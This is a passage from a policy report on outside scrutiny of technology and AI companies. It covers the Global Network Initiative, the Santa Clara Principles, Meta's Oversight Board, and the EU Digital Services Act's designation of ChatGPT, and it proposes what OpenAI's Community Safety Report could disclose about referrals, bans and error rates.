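**The Global Network Initiative** runs the closest thing to an audit of how companies handle government demands. Technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded it in 2008, after the Shi Tao case. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were among the first members. Outside assessors periodically examine each member company's procedures and a selection of real cases. The initiative's board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the initiative's principles.

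The assessors see files that the public cannot, which is this model's main attraction. However, the board found all three founding companies compliant in the first full round, published in January 2014, and US secrecy law kept the assessors from examining national security demands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had resigned from the initiative three months earlier because it thought such secrecy prevented member companies from being candid. The initiative also focuses on pressure from governments, so its assessors would need a wider remit to examine referrals that a company makes voluntarily.

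Civil liberties groups and academics published the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 and expanded them in 2021. The principles call on platforms to publish the number of removals and suspensions by type of violation, tell each penalised user which rule they broke, and let them appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision. Twelve large companies, including Google, endorsed the principles, but no one enforces them. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans would not meet them without a breakdown by reason.

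Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts. By the end of 2021 users had sent it more than a million appeals, and it had published 20 decisions, 14 of them against Meta. The Board chose difficult cases, so these results don't show how often Meta was wrong overall. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but told the company to replace the indefinite penalty with one based on clear rules.

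A similar board could not help most of the people who appealed to Anthropic, but it could explain publicly how a rule applies in hard cases, such as that of a dissident who posts under an invented biography. It would still depend on the company for its facts. In 2021 the Oversight Board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal.

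The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders legal powers that a voluntary scheme lacks. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The company had four months to comply, until about the end of the year (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026).

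OpenAI will then have to assess the risks ChatGPT poses to elections, public security and fundamental rights, and pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers will be able to apply for unpublished data through a national regulator. OpenAI may object that disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

Researchers' experience with social networks suggests that access to data will be difficult to get. The procedure for requesting unpublished data began only in October 2025. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted data that was already public. Privacy law will make private conversations harder to obtain. The company chooses the auditors, who will test compliance with the Act and may never examine a decision to call the police. Claude is not in the Act's strictest tier. Google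 Search and Microsoft's Bing have been since 2023, but the same rules do not necessarily cover the separate Gemini and Copilot apps.

### Whether more openness would help attackers

Developers object that operators learn from published reports, as the Chinese network that asked ChatGPT for better posting times may have done, and that publishing case files can expose victims again. These are good reasons to keep logs and detection rules private, but they don't apply to most totals. Anthropic already divides its child-safety reports by how it found the material. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. An offender would learn almost nothing from these totals about how to avoid either method. A developer could similarly divide its referrals by whether the first alert came from a classifier,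 another user or an outside tip.

Error rates are somewhat more sensitive. If a company announced that it missed nine out of ten banned users who returned, a hacker might decide to try again. Small totals can also identify people, since neighbours might easily guess who was referred if a small country had only one referral. Companies can publish ranges in such cases, as they do for national security demands, and give the exact figures to an auditor.

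A confidential audit would address both objections. The auditor could draw a random sample of closed cases, including flags that reviewers had dismissed, and publish only how often it disagreed with the company. The company should not choose the sample, because it could leave out its worst decisions. However, another outsider would read private conversations, which some users would dislike even if the auditor kept them secret.

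### What OpenAI's Community Safety Report would need to contain

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months. The company says the report will explain how it detects and responds to violence and other safety problems, and how effective its safeguards are. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to including referrals by country, bans, conversations that ChatGPT ended automatically or error rates for its age prediction. OpenAI will decide what counts as the "meaningful findings" it has promised.

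The report could answer part of each dispute over referrals if it included the following:

| Dispute | What OpenAI could publish |
|---|---|
| Whether it reports too many people or too few | Referrals by type of threat, what the police found, and later attacks by users whom reviewers had decided not to report |
| How much it intrudes on harmless users | Conversations that staff read and then dismissed; bans and account pauses that it reversed |
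| Whether the police receive too much | How often it sent a whole chat history, and how often only the alarming messages |
| Whether governments could misuse referrals | The countries and agencies that received them, and any change to the criteria that officials had requested |
| Whether the figures are reliable | The conclusions of an auditor who chose its own sample of cases |

The report is about community safety, particularly violence, so it may not cover hackers or propagandists. In that case, the totals missing from OpenAI's threat reports would have to be published separately.

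OpenAI loosened its referral criteria before the period that the first edition covers, so readers will not be able to see what the change did unless the company also includes the same figures for 2025.
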